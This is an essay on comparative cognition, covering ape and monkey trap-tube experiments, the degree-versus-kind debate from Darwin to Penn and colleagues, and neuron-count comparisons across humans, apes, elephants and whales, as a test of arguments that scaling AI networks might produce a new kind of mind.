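# Human and animal cognition, and what the difference implies for scaling AI

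## The question and how animal minds are tested

Comparative cognition is the experimental study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and reason. One of its oldest problems is why humans achieve so much more than their nearest relatives. Humans farm, write, do mathematics and live on every continent, while wild chimpanzees live in the forests and woodlands of equatorial Africa and use about twenty types of tool. Yet human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts in the same arrangement. Psychologists still disagree about whether the two minds differ in degree, as Darwin held, or in kind.

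The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly six or seven million years ago, though some genetic estimates put the split earlier. Chimpanzees and bonobos, which separated from each other later, are equally close to humans, and both are closer to humans than to gorillas. Where the human and chimpanzee genomes align, they differ at little more than one DNA letter in a hundred. The most obvious difference between the brains is size, about 1,350 cubic centimetres in humans and 400 in chimpanzees. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021), a review of the field, gives a ratio of three to one for both volume and number of neurons. It also lists differences in wiring, in the proportion of cortex and in how long the brain takes to mature, so the two brains are built alike only in their general layout.

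The species that would fill the gap are all extinct. Biologists call the species on the human side of the split hominins. They included the australopiths, who walked upright about four million years ago with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and later *Homo erectus*, whose brain averaged around two-thirds of the modern size. The Neanderthals, with brains as large as those of people today, died out only about 40,000 years ago, and their relatives the Denisovans are also extinct. Laland and Seed remark that humans would have looked less exceptional while these others were alive. Psychologists can test only living species, and a wide gap between those does not show that the change in between was sudden.

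Some people use these facts to argue about the future of AI. They reason that evolution made the human brain largely by enlarging an ape's brain, and that the resulting mind can do things no ape can. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI, have also improved through scaling, in which engineers make the networks larger and use more data and computation while keeping the design broadly the same. They conclude that further scaling might also produce a new kind of mind, perhaps quite abruptly.

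### How a comparative experiment works

That argument depends on a claim about what apes cannot do, and such claims come mostly from experiments. The experimenter picks a task that an animal can attempt without instructions, usually for food, and sets a passing score. An ape choosing between two ends of a tube will be right half the time by luck, so the experimenter might require fifteen correct choices out of twenty. An ape that only guesses will pass that test about once in fifty tries, but if twenty apes all guess, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three.

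An animal that meets the criterion is doing better than guessing, but it may have learned only what works with these particular objects. The experimenter checks this with a transfer test, which sets the same problem with new materials. Pigeons, for instance, can learn to peck a second photograph if it matches the first and a white square if it does not. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* (Zentall, 2023) reports that they still do this very well with new photographs, which they could not do if they had only memorised the old pairs. The earliest transfer trials provide the strongest evidence, because an animal that keeps earning food for right answers may learn the new version from scratch.

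The other worry is that an animal may be picking up cues the experimenter did not mean to give. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin, Clever Hans, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been watching for tiny movements that people unknowingly made as the taps reached the right number. Careful experimenters now make sure that the person with the animal either does not know the answer or is out of its sight, and that the animal cannot smell where the food is.

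### The trap tube

In one test, an animal has to use a stick to push a piece of food out of a clear plastic tube lying on its side. Halfway along the tube, a hole in the floor opens into a closed cup, the trap. Pushing from the correct end gets the food out, while pushing from the wrong end drops it into the trap. An animal that understands that unsupported objects fall through holes should choose correctly, but so might one that has learned over many trials which movement tends to bring food.

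*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)* (Visalberghi and Limongelli, 1994) reports on four capuchins that had 140 trials each. Three never did better than chance. The fourth, Rb, reached 95% over the last sixty trials by following a rule that didn't require understanding the trap: put the stick in at the end farther from the food. The rule worked because the trap was in the centre, so the food always lay nearer to one end. The experimenters then moved the trap off centre so that the rule gave the wrong answer. Rb kept following it and got the food about one time in five.

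Two chimpanzees coped with the same change, making no more than three errors each. Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, took this as a sign that the pair understood the causal relation. The result rules out the distance rule, but Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020) point out in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* that the chimpanzees could still have followed a rule of pushing the food away from the trap, wherever it was. Experimenters tried to address this by turning the tube over, so that the trap sat harmlessly on top. Megan, a chimpanzee in psychologist Daniel Povinelli's laboratory, still pushed from the far end on 39 of 40 trials, and Povinelli's group concluded that she did not understand how the trap worked.

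| What guides the animal | Trap in the centre | Trap off centre | Trap upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Push from the end farther from the food" | Succeeds | Fails | Pushes from the far end |
| "Push the food away from the trap" | Succeeds | Succeeds | Avoids the trap needlessly |
| Knowledge that food falls through holes | Succeeds | Succeeds | Either end, unless habit or caution decides |

Failing the harmless-trap control does not show a misunderstanding of traps, because an animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless one. Adult humans understand holes, yet they fail this control too, and *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* lists the problem among the weaknesses of the trap tube. Ten undergraduates who had to push sweets out of such tubes never lost one to a working trap that they could have avoided. When the trap was harmless and the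 sweet was nearer to one end, they still pushed from the end farther from the sweet on 36 of 40 trials, apparently because it then had less distance to travel.

Martin-Ordas and Call (2009), in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, devised a cleaner control. They left the cup visible under the tube and removed only the hole. Of eight apes that had already mastered a trap tube, four responded to the hole itself and not just to the look or position of the cup. In another experiment, which needed no tools, 31 apes had to choose which of two upturned cups hid the food after one cup had slid across a gap and nothing had fallen out. They did better than chance from the first trial. But success on one trap problem correlated with success on another for only some pairs of problems. Martin-Ordas and Call suspect that apes' knowledge of traps is too concrete to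 transfer between tasks that look different.

The movements a task demands can matter as much as its logic. Mulcahy and Call let ten apes rake the food towards themselves as well as push it away. Three of them then avoided the trap only when the trap was functional, but failed the original version, in which they had to push. In a related problem, the ape uses a rake to pull food across a table with a hole in it. Martin-Ordas and Call report that fewer than 10% of chimpanzees chose correctly within twenty trials when the rakes were already in position, but 74% of subjects succeeded within ten trials when they could place the rake themselves. A failure rate that depends this much on how the ape handles the tool is a poor measure of causal understanding.

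Young children also find the tube hard. In Horner and Whiten (2007), three- and four-year-olds struggled and copied a demonstrator's actions whether or not the actions had any effect, while five- and six-year-olds mastered the task. The best evidence in this line of work for a difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from transfer tests in which an object that was an obstacle may become a useful support. Laland and Seed report that preschoolers typically pass these tests and most chimpanzees do not.

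### Where the comparisons go wrong

An experimenter can tell an adult human, or a child old enough to follow speech, what to do. With an animal, Zentall explains, the instructions have to be part of the task, so a failure may mean that the animal lacks the ability or that it never worked out what the experimenter wanted. In one experiment on whether chimpanzees look for explanations, chimpanzees and children had to stand blocks upright, but some of the blocks would not stand. The chimpanzees learned the goal through shaping, over about twenty sessions and sometimes more, while the children had a short demonstration, a spoken instruction and two practice trials. *Do Nonhumans Seek Explanations?* gives this difference as a reason for caution about the result, since the children may have explored the faulty blocks only because they knew exactly what was supposed to happen.

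Unequal training can also exaggerate how well apes perform relative to humans. A young chimpanzee became famous for beating university students at remembering the positions of items on a screen, but it had practised a great deal and the students had not. Laland and Seed note that other students given equivalent training substantially outperformed the chimpanzee.

Results can also depend on which chimpanzees an experimenter tests. Most live in zoos, sanctuaries or laboratories, and their histories differ much more than those of children from one nursery school. *Chimpanzees’ (Pan troglodytes) problem-solving skills are influenced by housing facility* compares animals at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda with animals at a German zoo. Of the 40 sanctuary chimpanzees, 25 reached food by a detour without physically exploring the apparatus first, while none of the 19 zoo chimpanzees did. The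 zoo chimpanzees did better at a different task.

Some of these gaps close when the experimenter changes a detail. In the floating-peanut task, a peanut lies at the bottom of a narrow tube, and the ape can raise it by carrying water in its mouth and adding it to the tube. Chimpanzees in Leipzig all failed, while five of 24 at Ngamba got the peanut. The difference disappeared when the experimenters gave the Leipzig group a new water dispenser. *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)* suggests that the Leipzig apes probably failed at first because they had come to see their old dispenser only as something to drink from. About half of the six- and eight-year-old children solved the problem, and the four-year-olds failed.

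Rearing probably doesn't explain the whole difference between apes and children. Apes that grow up among humans do outperform other apes on some tests, so a benchmark of what chimpanzees can do will vary with how they were raised. But Laland and Seed point out that even these apes still differ clearly from humans.

Children are tested by adults of their own species, while apes are tested by humans, often on how well they interpret human behaviour. Many experiments ask whether an animal will follow a pointing finger to hidden food, and most apes do badly. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, find this unsurprising, since wild apes compete for food and have little reason to expect anyone to tell them where it is. Chimpanzees did better in one study when the experimenter reached towards the right container as if to grab the food. Schubiger and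 colleagues note that the apes in that version also had to open a panel before choosing, which may have made them pay more attention.

Small sample size may be the most serious problem. The trap-tube results above rest on groups of four, eight or ten animals, and often on one or two successful individuals in each. Replications are rare. Developers of human intelligence tests routinely check that a task measures what it should and gives the same result when repeated, but developers of animal tests seldom do. Schubiger and colleagues found mixed results where researchers had checked. Chimpanzees who repeated thirteen tasks after two years performed much as before overall, but the scores of tamarin monkeys correlated only weakly from one session to another.

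Most of these errors lead researchers to underestimate apes, while few lead them to underestimate children. A single failure by apes is therefore weak evidence that they lack an ability. The evidence is much stronger when apes from different places, with a fair amount of practice, fail several well-designed tasks.

### Simple and rich explanations

Even when an ape succeeds in a good experiment, psychologists may still disagree about how it did so. One tradition follows a rule that the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out in 1894, that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one can explain what it did. On this view, they should prefer learned association to causal reasoning as an explanation until association has been ruled out. Primatologists such as Frans de Waal have defended the opposite presumption for humans' close relatives. They argue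 that if humans and chimpanzees behave alike in similar circumstances, the simpler assumption is that they think alike, because otherwise evolution must have produced the same behaviour in two different ways.

Both presumptions have weak points. Kinship is an unreliable guide to ability. Bräuer and colleagues cite jays and ravens that match apes on several tests of planning and causal reasoning, though the last common ancestor of birds and apes lived some 300 million years ago. Morgan's rule treats association and thought as competing explanations. Vonk (2016), in *Advances in Animal Cognition*, complains that researchers must still defend their findings against associative accounts, as if forming and generalising an association involved no cognition. From the first trial, grey parrots that hear no rattle from a shaken box choose the other box. *Grey parrots use inferential reasoning based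 on acoustic cues alone* favours causal understanding as the explanation, but concedes that the birds might have learned a complex rule within that trial. It treats understanding and learning as processes that work together. Zentall infers that the human habit of persisting with a losing course of action may need no elaborate explanation either, because pigeons do much the same.

In *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?* (2020), Povinelli argues that the dispute has stalled because of deeper problems that the field mostly does not acknowledge. Any animal that thinks about causes as such must also represent the visible objects and events from which it infers them. A sceptic can then ask whether those plainer representations alone would have produced the same behaviour, and for most experiments they would have. The trap-tube experiments partly support this argument, since the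 animals' behaviour under each new control could still be explained by another rule. But the rules had to become more elaborate as the controls improved, and eventually a long list of special rules is no longer the simpler hypothesis.

The argument continues over newer tasks. In one, an experimenter drops a reward into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and the only sure way to catch it is to hold a hand under each exit. Children do this from the age of three or four. In 2023 Engelmann and colleagues argued from an adapted version that chimpanzees also prepare for alternative outcomes, and objected that covering two exits does not come naturally to them. The reply, *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, cites earlier experiments with 14 apes and monkeys. Five of them covered both exits without training or demonstration, so they were evidently able to make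 the movement. But all five went back to covering one exit on later trials, which would be odd if they understood that the reward could come out of either.

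## Degree and kind: what the distinction means

Charles Darwin gave the classic statement of continuity between human and animal minds in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He called the difference between them immense, but "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He imagined an ape assessing its own abilities. It could plan to rob a garden and crack nuts with a stone, but it would have to admit that it could not shape a stone into a tool or solve a mathematical problem. Darwin still thought animals had memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason in at least an early form.

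In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), the psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued against Darwin that there is a deep break between human minds and all others, because only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations. Many of the commentators published alongside the article objected that mental abilities lie on a continuum. But Penn and colleagues had already said in a note that all differences in biology are "ultimately a matter of degree". One commentator, the psychologist Edward Wasserman, asked whether they could hold both views. In their closing reply, they decided that "Darwin's Triumph" would have been a better title.

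Whether human and animal minds differ in degree or in kind is more than one question. A difference of degree usually means that two minds have the same capacities in different amounts, while a difference of kind means that one has a capacity or mechanism the other lacks. But people also use these terms to describe how a difference arose and what resulted from it.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether humans differ from other animals in degree or kind may want to know whether humans evolved from an ape-like ancestor in small steps or in a jump. Darwin and his critics both say it happened in small steps.

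Someone who asks whether human and animal minds differ in degree or in kind may want to know whether the human brain contains a new mechanism or only more of an old one. Darwin's sentence does not address this. Penn and colleagues think evolution added something new, and they doubt that a bigger brain or more processing capacity would have been enough.

The real disagreement is over whether animals lack certain abilities or just have them in a weaker form, and it is smaller than the title *Darwin's mistake* suggests. Darwin allowed that abstraction and self-consciousness might be unique to humans. If so, he thought, they could be "incidental results" of other highly advanced faculties, which themselves depended mainly on long use of language. He therefore accepted that a difference of degree in some faculties might produce others that animals do not have. Penn and colleagues say outright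 that every living nonhuman animal lacks one central ability.

Lastly, the question may be about effects on the world. Nobody in this debate disputes that chimpanzees have no counterpart to farms, writing and cities. The abilities of humans and chimpanzees may still differ less than these effects do, since a modest advantage can have large consequences if it builds up over generations.

The answers to these questions can differ. Darwin pointed out that nobody can say at what age a child becomes capable of abstraction. A newborn cannot think abstractly and an adult can, so the child gradually acquires an ability it once lacked. Similarly, apes may entirely lack some human abilities even if humans evolved gradually, and those abilities need not have appeared suddenly.

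The argument about scaling AI depends on two claims, that the human brain is mainly an enlarged version of an ape's and that the enlargement produced something new in kind. If the first is false, enlarging an artificial network is not a comparable change, and if the second is false, the comparison gives no reason to expect anything dramatic from AI. Penn and colleagues support the claim that humans have a new ability but reject the claim that size produced it, so their view does not support the argument as a whole.

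### Thresholds

In a threshold effect, a small change in a quantity can produce a new kind of outcome, one that is absent below a certain value. In a nuclear chain reaction, for example, a nucleus that splits releases neutrons that may split other nuclei. The reproduction number, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes. If a reaction begins with 1,000 splits, the expected number after *n* generations is 1,000 × *k*ⁿ.

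| Reproduction number | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 900 | 349 | Less than 1 |
| 1.1 | 1,100 | 2,594 | About 13.8 million |

After one generation the two reactions look much alike. After ten, the reaction at 1.1 is about seven times the size of the one at 0.9, which could still pass for a difference of degree. But the reaction at 0.9 is dying out and will produce about 10,000 splits in total, while the reaction at 1.1 will keep growing until it runs short of fuel or something else stops it. Both have the same mechanism, a neutron hitting a nucleus.

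A threshold can have warning signs. When *k* is below 1, the total number of splits is the starting number divided by (1 − *k*), so 1,000 splits lead to 10,000 in all at 0.9, 20,000 at 0.95 and 100,000 at 0.99. Anyone measuring these totals would see them climb steeply before the reaction became self-sustaining. Once *k* is above 1, raising it further makes the reaction grow faster but does not cross a second threshold. At 1.3, for example, the reaction reaches about 13,800 splits in the tenth generation, far more than at 1.1.

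In his commentary on the 2008 article, the psychologist Gordon Burghardt applied this idea to minds, using the philosopher Mortimer Adler's distinctions between several meanings of "difference of kind". Some differences only appear to be of kind, because the cases in between are missing. Others are real but "superficial", like the difference between water and ice, where a continuous change in temperature produces a new state at a threshold. Adler called a difference "radical" only if no continuous change could produce it. Burghardt thought that Penn and colleagues were describing a threshold, and that their opponents thought the difference only appeared to be of kind because intermediates were missing.

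Penn and colleagues rejected the description, replying that human and ape brains do not differ only along one continuous quantity such as size or number of neurons. The chain reaction shows only that thresholds are possible, so it cannot settle this dispute. For a chain reaction, physicists can name the quantity that matters, the value at which the outcome changes, and why it changes. People who say that enough information capacity yields new kinds of thought are proposing a threshold for minds, but they cannot yet specify it so exactly.

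Powered flight is a less tidy example and may be closer to the case of minds. A flying squirrel glides on a flap of skin between its limbs and loses height as it goes. A bat's wing has the same basic forelimb bones, with very long fingers, and the bat can gain height by flapping it. The squirrel is less able than the bat to stay in the air, and it can't gain height in the air under its own power at all. Whether an ability is weak or absent therefore depends partly on how one describes it.

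The same choice comes up with Darwin's ape, which uses stones but does not shape them. Later research made even that example doubtful, and Burghardt notes that Darwin underestimated apes' toolmaking. A claim that animals lack an ability is more useful if researchers say beforehand what would count as having it. Wasserman complained that Penn and colleagues had not done this. Penn and colleagues replied with a list of experiments that could prove them wrong without requiring any animal to speak.

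Flight also shows that a new outcome may require a change of design. Doubling a gliding animal's length, width and height would give it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so each square centimetre of wing would have to support twice as much weight. To fly, the ancestors of bats needed differently shaped limbs, stronger flight muscles and better control, each of which could have developed gradually.

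| Case | How it arose | Mechanism | Ability on the lower side | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction passing 1 | Small change | Same | Sustained growth absent | New in type |
| Gliding to powered flight | Probably small steps | Old parts, much altered | Weak or absent, depending on the description | New in type |
| Humans and apes, according to Darwin | Small steps | Not addressed | Mostly weaker | Very large |
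| Humans and apes, according to Penn and colleagues | Small steps | Partly new | One central ability absent | New in type |

### The missing relatives

Suppose a person stood in a row with their mother, their mother's mother, and so on back to the last ancestor shared with chimpanzees. At 25 years per generation, the row would include about 250,000 ancestors, none of whom would differ much from her mother. If the ancestors then left, an observer comparing the person with a chimpanzee would see a wide gap, though neither had changed.

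Darwin compared the ant with the scale insect, a relative of aphids. The young female scale insect attaches herself to a plant, sucks its sap and never moves again, while ants build nests, post sentries and keep aphids for their honeydew. Darwin judged this mental difference to be greater than the one between humans and the highest of the other mammals, yet naturalists still put both in the class of insects. Other living insects fill the gap between them, whereas Darwin thought the species between humans and apes had died out. He expected the gap between humans and other animals to widen when the apes died out too.

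In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, a commentary on the article by Penn and colleagues, Suddendorf (2008) argues that the real reason for the apparent discontinuity is that the Neanderthals and other close relatives died out. Any explanation of the gap's present width must therefore also explain why those relatives disappeared, and Suddendorf thinks modern humans may have contributed to their extinction. If the great apes die out too, people a few generations from now will have only monkeys for comparison, and the human mind will look more exceptional even though it has not improved.

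Penn and colleagues agree that there would be no significant break if every organism that ever lived were still alive. This may concede too much. In a series of chain reactions whose reproduction numbers rise from 0.9 to 1.1 in tiny steps, no intermediate is missing, yet the reactions below 1 die out and those above 1 grow. Similarly, a complete line of ancestors would guarantee that mothers and daughters were alike, but not that what groups of them could achieve changed just as smoothly.

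Extinction explains why no living species falls between humans and chimpanzees, but not why humans ended up so far from chimpanzees when both lineages had the same time to evolve.

### Whether minds lie on a single scale

To say that one mind has more of something than another, we need a scale on which to place them both. Darwin assumed he could compare the gap between two insects with the gap between two mammals. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, criticise his famous sentence for using likeness to humans as the scale for an animal's mind. They point out that each living lineage is the endpoint of its own evolution, not a stage on the way to ours.

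The case for a single scale draws on tests of people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call what the tests share general intelligence. If species that are good at one problem are usually good at the rest, a general capacity for flexible problem solving would be a simple explanation. Distant lineages could have evolved this capacity independently, as birds and bats evolved wings. That would help explain why jays and ravens match apes on several quite different tests. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (Barton and Barrett, 2025) describes this as the dominant view in comparative psychology, but rejects it. Supporters of the view often use brain size or neuron count as a rough measure of intelligence.

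Someone who places humans and animals on one scale of intelligence need not think that animals are spread out along it. As Barton and Barrett recall, the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that once researchers allow for differences in senses and movement, they have too little evidence to say that any species other than humans is more intelligent than another.

Barton and Barrett object that nobody can separate a purely mental ability from the senses and movement. Most of an octopus's neurons are in ganglia in its arms, and a severed arm keeps exploring in complex ways. The body matters in humans too. After watching someone hide a toy in one place several times, infants will often reach there again even when they have seen it go somewhere else. Psychologists have treated this as a test of whether the child has a stable idea of the object. Yet a baby who fails can pass if an experimenter attaches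 weights to its arms at a certain point in the test, or stands it up instead of sitting it down.

Brains also differ in which parts have grown. *Heliconius* butterflies feed on pollen and remember routes between distant plants. Their mushroom bodies, a part of the insect brain involved in learning, are greatly enlarged. Leadbeater and Thornton report that these butterflies have better long-term visual memory than their relatives but are no better at learning smells. Among mammals, *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (Willemet, 2013) compares monkeys and apes with carnivores whose medulla, part of the brainstem, is the same size. On average, the monkeys and apes have about twice as much neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain. Willemet concludes that nothing can be inferred about the intelligence of elephants and whales from their large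 brains alone.

These findings count heavily against ranking all animals by one number, but they do not rule out general abilities. An enlargement helped only visual memory in one group of butterflies, but it might bring a broader improvement in some other group. The infant experiments show that success depends on the body, though something more general may also contribute. The force of the objection also depends on which species are compared. Barton and Barrett liken using brain size to judging engines by their number of cylinders, a measure that becomes less informative the more the vehicles differ. Humans and chimpanzees have similar eyes and hands, so a common set of tests is more reasonable for them than for humans and octopuses.

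Barton and Barrett also see no reason why the trait that makes humans unusual should be the same one that varies among other species. If it isn't, a trend that fits our close relatives, the monkeys and apes, might still not describe what happened in humans. They offer this as a likely default, not a finding, but anyone who extends such a trend to humans, or from brains to artificial networks, is assuming the opposite.

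The word "intelligent" does not require a single scale. Barton and Barrett accept calling behaviour intelligent in very different species, as long as nobody infers similar mental processes from it. On that usage, "more intelligent" means better at a stated set of tasks, and the ranking may depend on how much each task counts. Suppose one species scores 8 at opening puzzle boxes and 4 at remembering where food is, while another scores 5 and 6. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5.5, but if memory counts double, the second is ahead, 5.7 to 5.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that researchers tend to avoid asking which animals are smarter, and the ranking's dependence on these weights is a good reason to avoid the question.

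If one species does at least as well as another on every task in a set, and better on some, it comes out ahead however we weight the tasks. Adult humans come close to this when compared with chimpanzees on a broad range of mental tasks, including the memory test on which a well-practised young chimpanzee beat untrained students. A comparison between a chimpanzee and an octopus may have no overall answer.

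## Is the human brain an enlarged primate brain?

Arguments from ape brains to AI depend on the claim that the human brain is mainly an enlarged ape brain. The evidence for this claim has improved in the last twenty years, but it supports only part of it. The human brain has about as many neurons as biologists would expect in a primate brain of its weight. But it is very large for the human body, it matures slowly, and its development depends partly on genes that no other living species has. The brain's growth as human ancestors evolved also matches the record of stone tools only loosely.

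### Brain size and body size

Biologists usually start from allometry, the study of how the size of one body part changes with the size of another or of the whole body. Across species the relation often follows a power law:

brain mass = *a* × (body mass)ᵇ

The constant *a* sets the general level, and the exponent *b* determines how quickly brain mass increases with body mass. If *b* were 1, an animal with twice the body mass would have twice the brain mass. If *b* were two-thirds, a common estimate, it would have about 1.6 times the brain mass. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the power law becomes a straight line with slope *b*, so species that lie far from it are easy to see. Humans lie close to the line on some graphs of this kind. For example, *Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025) finds that human bodies use energy at about the rate expected of mammals their size.

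In the 1970s the psychologist Harry Jerison used the line for mammals to define the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the mass expected for its body. In his formula, the expected brain mass is 0.12 times the two-thirds power of body mass, with both masses in grams. This gives 194 grams for a person weighing 65 kilograms. A human brain of 1,350 grams therefore has an EQ of about 7, the highest of any mammal. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever showed a graph of brain mass against body mass in a 2024 talk about scaling.

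Herculano-Houzel (2009) argues in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that EQ is a poor guide to ability. Capuchin monkeys have much higher EQs than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. The human EQ also depends heavily on which animals are in the comparison, and falls to a little over 3 when the expected brain mass is based only on monkeys and apes. In Herculano-Houzel's own sample of primates, which included no great apes, the human brain was within 10% of the expected mass. She suggests that great apes have unusually large bodies for their brains, rather than humans having unusually large brains for their bodies.

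### Counting neurons

Comparing brains by weight alone can be misleading. Cows and chimpanzees behave very differently, yet their brains both weigh about 400 grams, according to a chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Brains of equal weight might contain very different numbers of neurons, but for a long time nobody had good counts. Textbooks put the number in the human brain at 100 billion, but when Herculano-Houzel and a colleague asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 where that figure came from, none could name a source.

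Researchers usually counted brain cells by stereology. In this method, a researcher cuts the tissue into thin slices, counts the cells inside small sampling frames under a microscope, and scales the count up to the volume of the whole structure. Neurons are packed much more densely in some places than in others, so an accurate estimate depends on sampling enough places.

In 2005 Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published another method, the isotropic fractionator, which counts cells by turning the brain into soup. The researcher separates the main parts of the brain and grinds each piece in a detergent that dissolves the cells' membranes but leaves their nuclei whole. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so a few tiny samples can represent the entire piece. A blue dye marks every nucleus, and a red antibody sticks to a protein that most neurons have in their nuclei and other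 cells lack. If 0.0001 millilitres of the soup contains 200 blue nuclei and there are 50 millilitres in all, the piece had 100 million cells. If 30% of the nuclei are also red, 30 million of those cells were neurons. Grinding destroys the connections between cells, so the method cannot show how the neurons were wired.

Herculano-Houzel used counts from many species to fit power laws relating brain mass to the number of neurons, *N*. Brain mass is proportional to *N* to the power 1.55 in rodents and 1.056 in non-human primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent brain about 35 times as heavy, but a primate brain only about 11 times as heavy. Rodent species with more neurons also have larger neurons, while average neuron size hardly changes across primate species.

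From these exponents, we can predict how heavy a rodent's brain would be if it had 86 billion neurons, the usual figure for humans. The capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a brain of 75 grams. Eighty-six billion is about 54 times as many, and 54 to the power 1.55 is about 480, so the brain would weigh about 480 times as much, or 36 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel's fit to all the rodents gives 35 kilograms. The heaviest real brains, those of sperm whales, weigh 8 to 10 kilograms.

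| Starting animal | Brain mass | Neurons | Exponent | Predicted brain mass with 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 1.55 | 36 kg |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.056 | 1.4 kg |

The human brains that Herculano-Houzel's group counted weighed 1.5 kilograms on average. Her rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of that weight, close to the 86 billion counted. This is the main evidence for calling the human brain a scaled-up primate brain. The fit is worse in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which reasoning and planning depend. The rule predicts 25 billion neurons there, but the count was 16 billion, about a third fewer. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectation, which seems to understate the gap. But the shortfall doesn't support the view that humans have more cortical neurons than a primate with such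 a large brain should have.

A larger primate brain is also wired somewhat differently from a smaller one. In a cortex with more neurons, a smaller share of them send fibres to distant regions. The chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* estimates that the number of these long-distance neurons rises with the total number of cortical neurons to the power 0.841. A cortex with three times as many neurons would have only about two and a half times as many long-distance ones. Some differences in wiring between human and ape brains may therefore result from the difference in size.

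### How many brains the figure rests on

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) worked out the individual counts from the published averages and range: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. Their standard deviation is 8.1 billion, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average in men (t-distribution, n = 4).

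Goriely found only one other study that had used the method on whole human brains. It covered five women aged 71 to 84, who averaged 67 billion neurons, and all of them had fewer than any of the men. The women were older and had lighter brains, and the two laboratories may have differed slightly, but nobody knows how much each factor contributed to the gap. Goriely concludes that we don't know the number of neurons in the human brain.

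Two neuroscientists replied in the same journal in 2025. In *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025), Lent defends that figure but recommends using such estimates cautiously and stresses how hard it is to study human brains after death. According to a summary on the blog Darwinian Conservatism, *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), Christopher von Bartheld agreed that it would be absurd to say that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, since people differ, but argued that rough averages and ranges are still useful.

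Goriely is right that four brains are too few to establish a figure as exact as 86 billion, but comparisons with apes don't need that much precision. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex, with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Chimpanzees probably have 6 to 7 billion cortical neurons, so humans would have between one and a half and three and a half times as many.

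### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, so they are a test of the claim that the number of neurons explains human ability. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in the African elephant's brain, three times the human figure. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, and only 5.6 billion were in the cortex. The claim therefore has to be about the number of neurons in the cortex rather than in the whole brain.

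| Species | Neurons in the cortex | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 16 billion | Fractionator, four men |
| Chimpanzee | 6–7 billion | Fractionator, probably extrapolated from the visual cortex |
| Gorilla | About 9 billion | Inferred from cell counts in the cerebellum |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | Fractionator, half the brain of one animal |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37.2 billion | Stereology, ten animals |
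| Short-finned pilot whale | About 3 billion | Predicted from fractionator counts of related land mammals |

Whales are a more serious problem for explaining human cognition by neuron count. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used stereology on long-finned pilot whales and found almost twice as many neocortical neurons as the same method gives for humans. It concluded that the absolute number of neurons does not explain why humans are cognitively superior to whales. A later study put the orca's count even higher, at 43 billion.

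Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators reply that these counts are far too high. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used the fractionator and found 3.2 billion cortical neurons, where an earlier stereological study of minke whales had found 12.8 billion. They attribute the higher count to undersampling, because the earlier researchers examined only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 neurons in each pilot whale, so each one represents nearly 190 million in their estimate. The two methods give roughly the same number of other cells in the minke whale's cortex, so the dispute is only about the neurons.

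Undersampling may not be the whole explanation. A small sample makes an estimate less precise, but it biases the estimate upwards only if the samples come mostly from dense areas, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons. Researchers who had predicted the lower count obtained it from a single minke whale. A 2018 thesis also gives a fractionator count of 11.8 billion for a short-finned pilot whale, about four times the prediction. *Do the Large Cetacean Brains Deny the "Human Advantage"* (2026) describes an exchange in which Herculano-Houzel said that this brain had spent so long in preservative that nobody could be sure which nuclei belonged to neurons.

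*Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, a paper by researchers who use the rival method, accepts that the fractionator can give reliable totals if the stain identifies the cells correctly. Results from the two methods have also agreed in direct comparisons where the stereologists took enough samples. A fractionator count of a well-preserved pilot whale or orca brain would do most to settle the matter.

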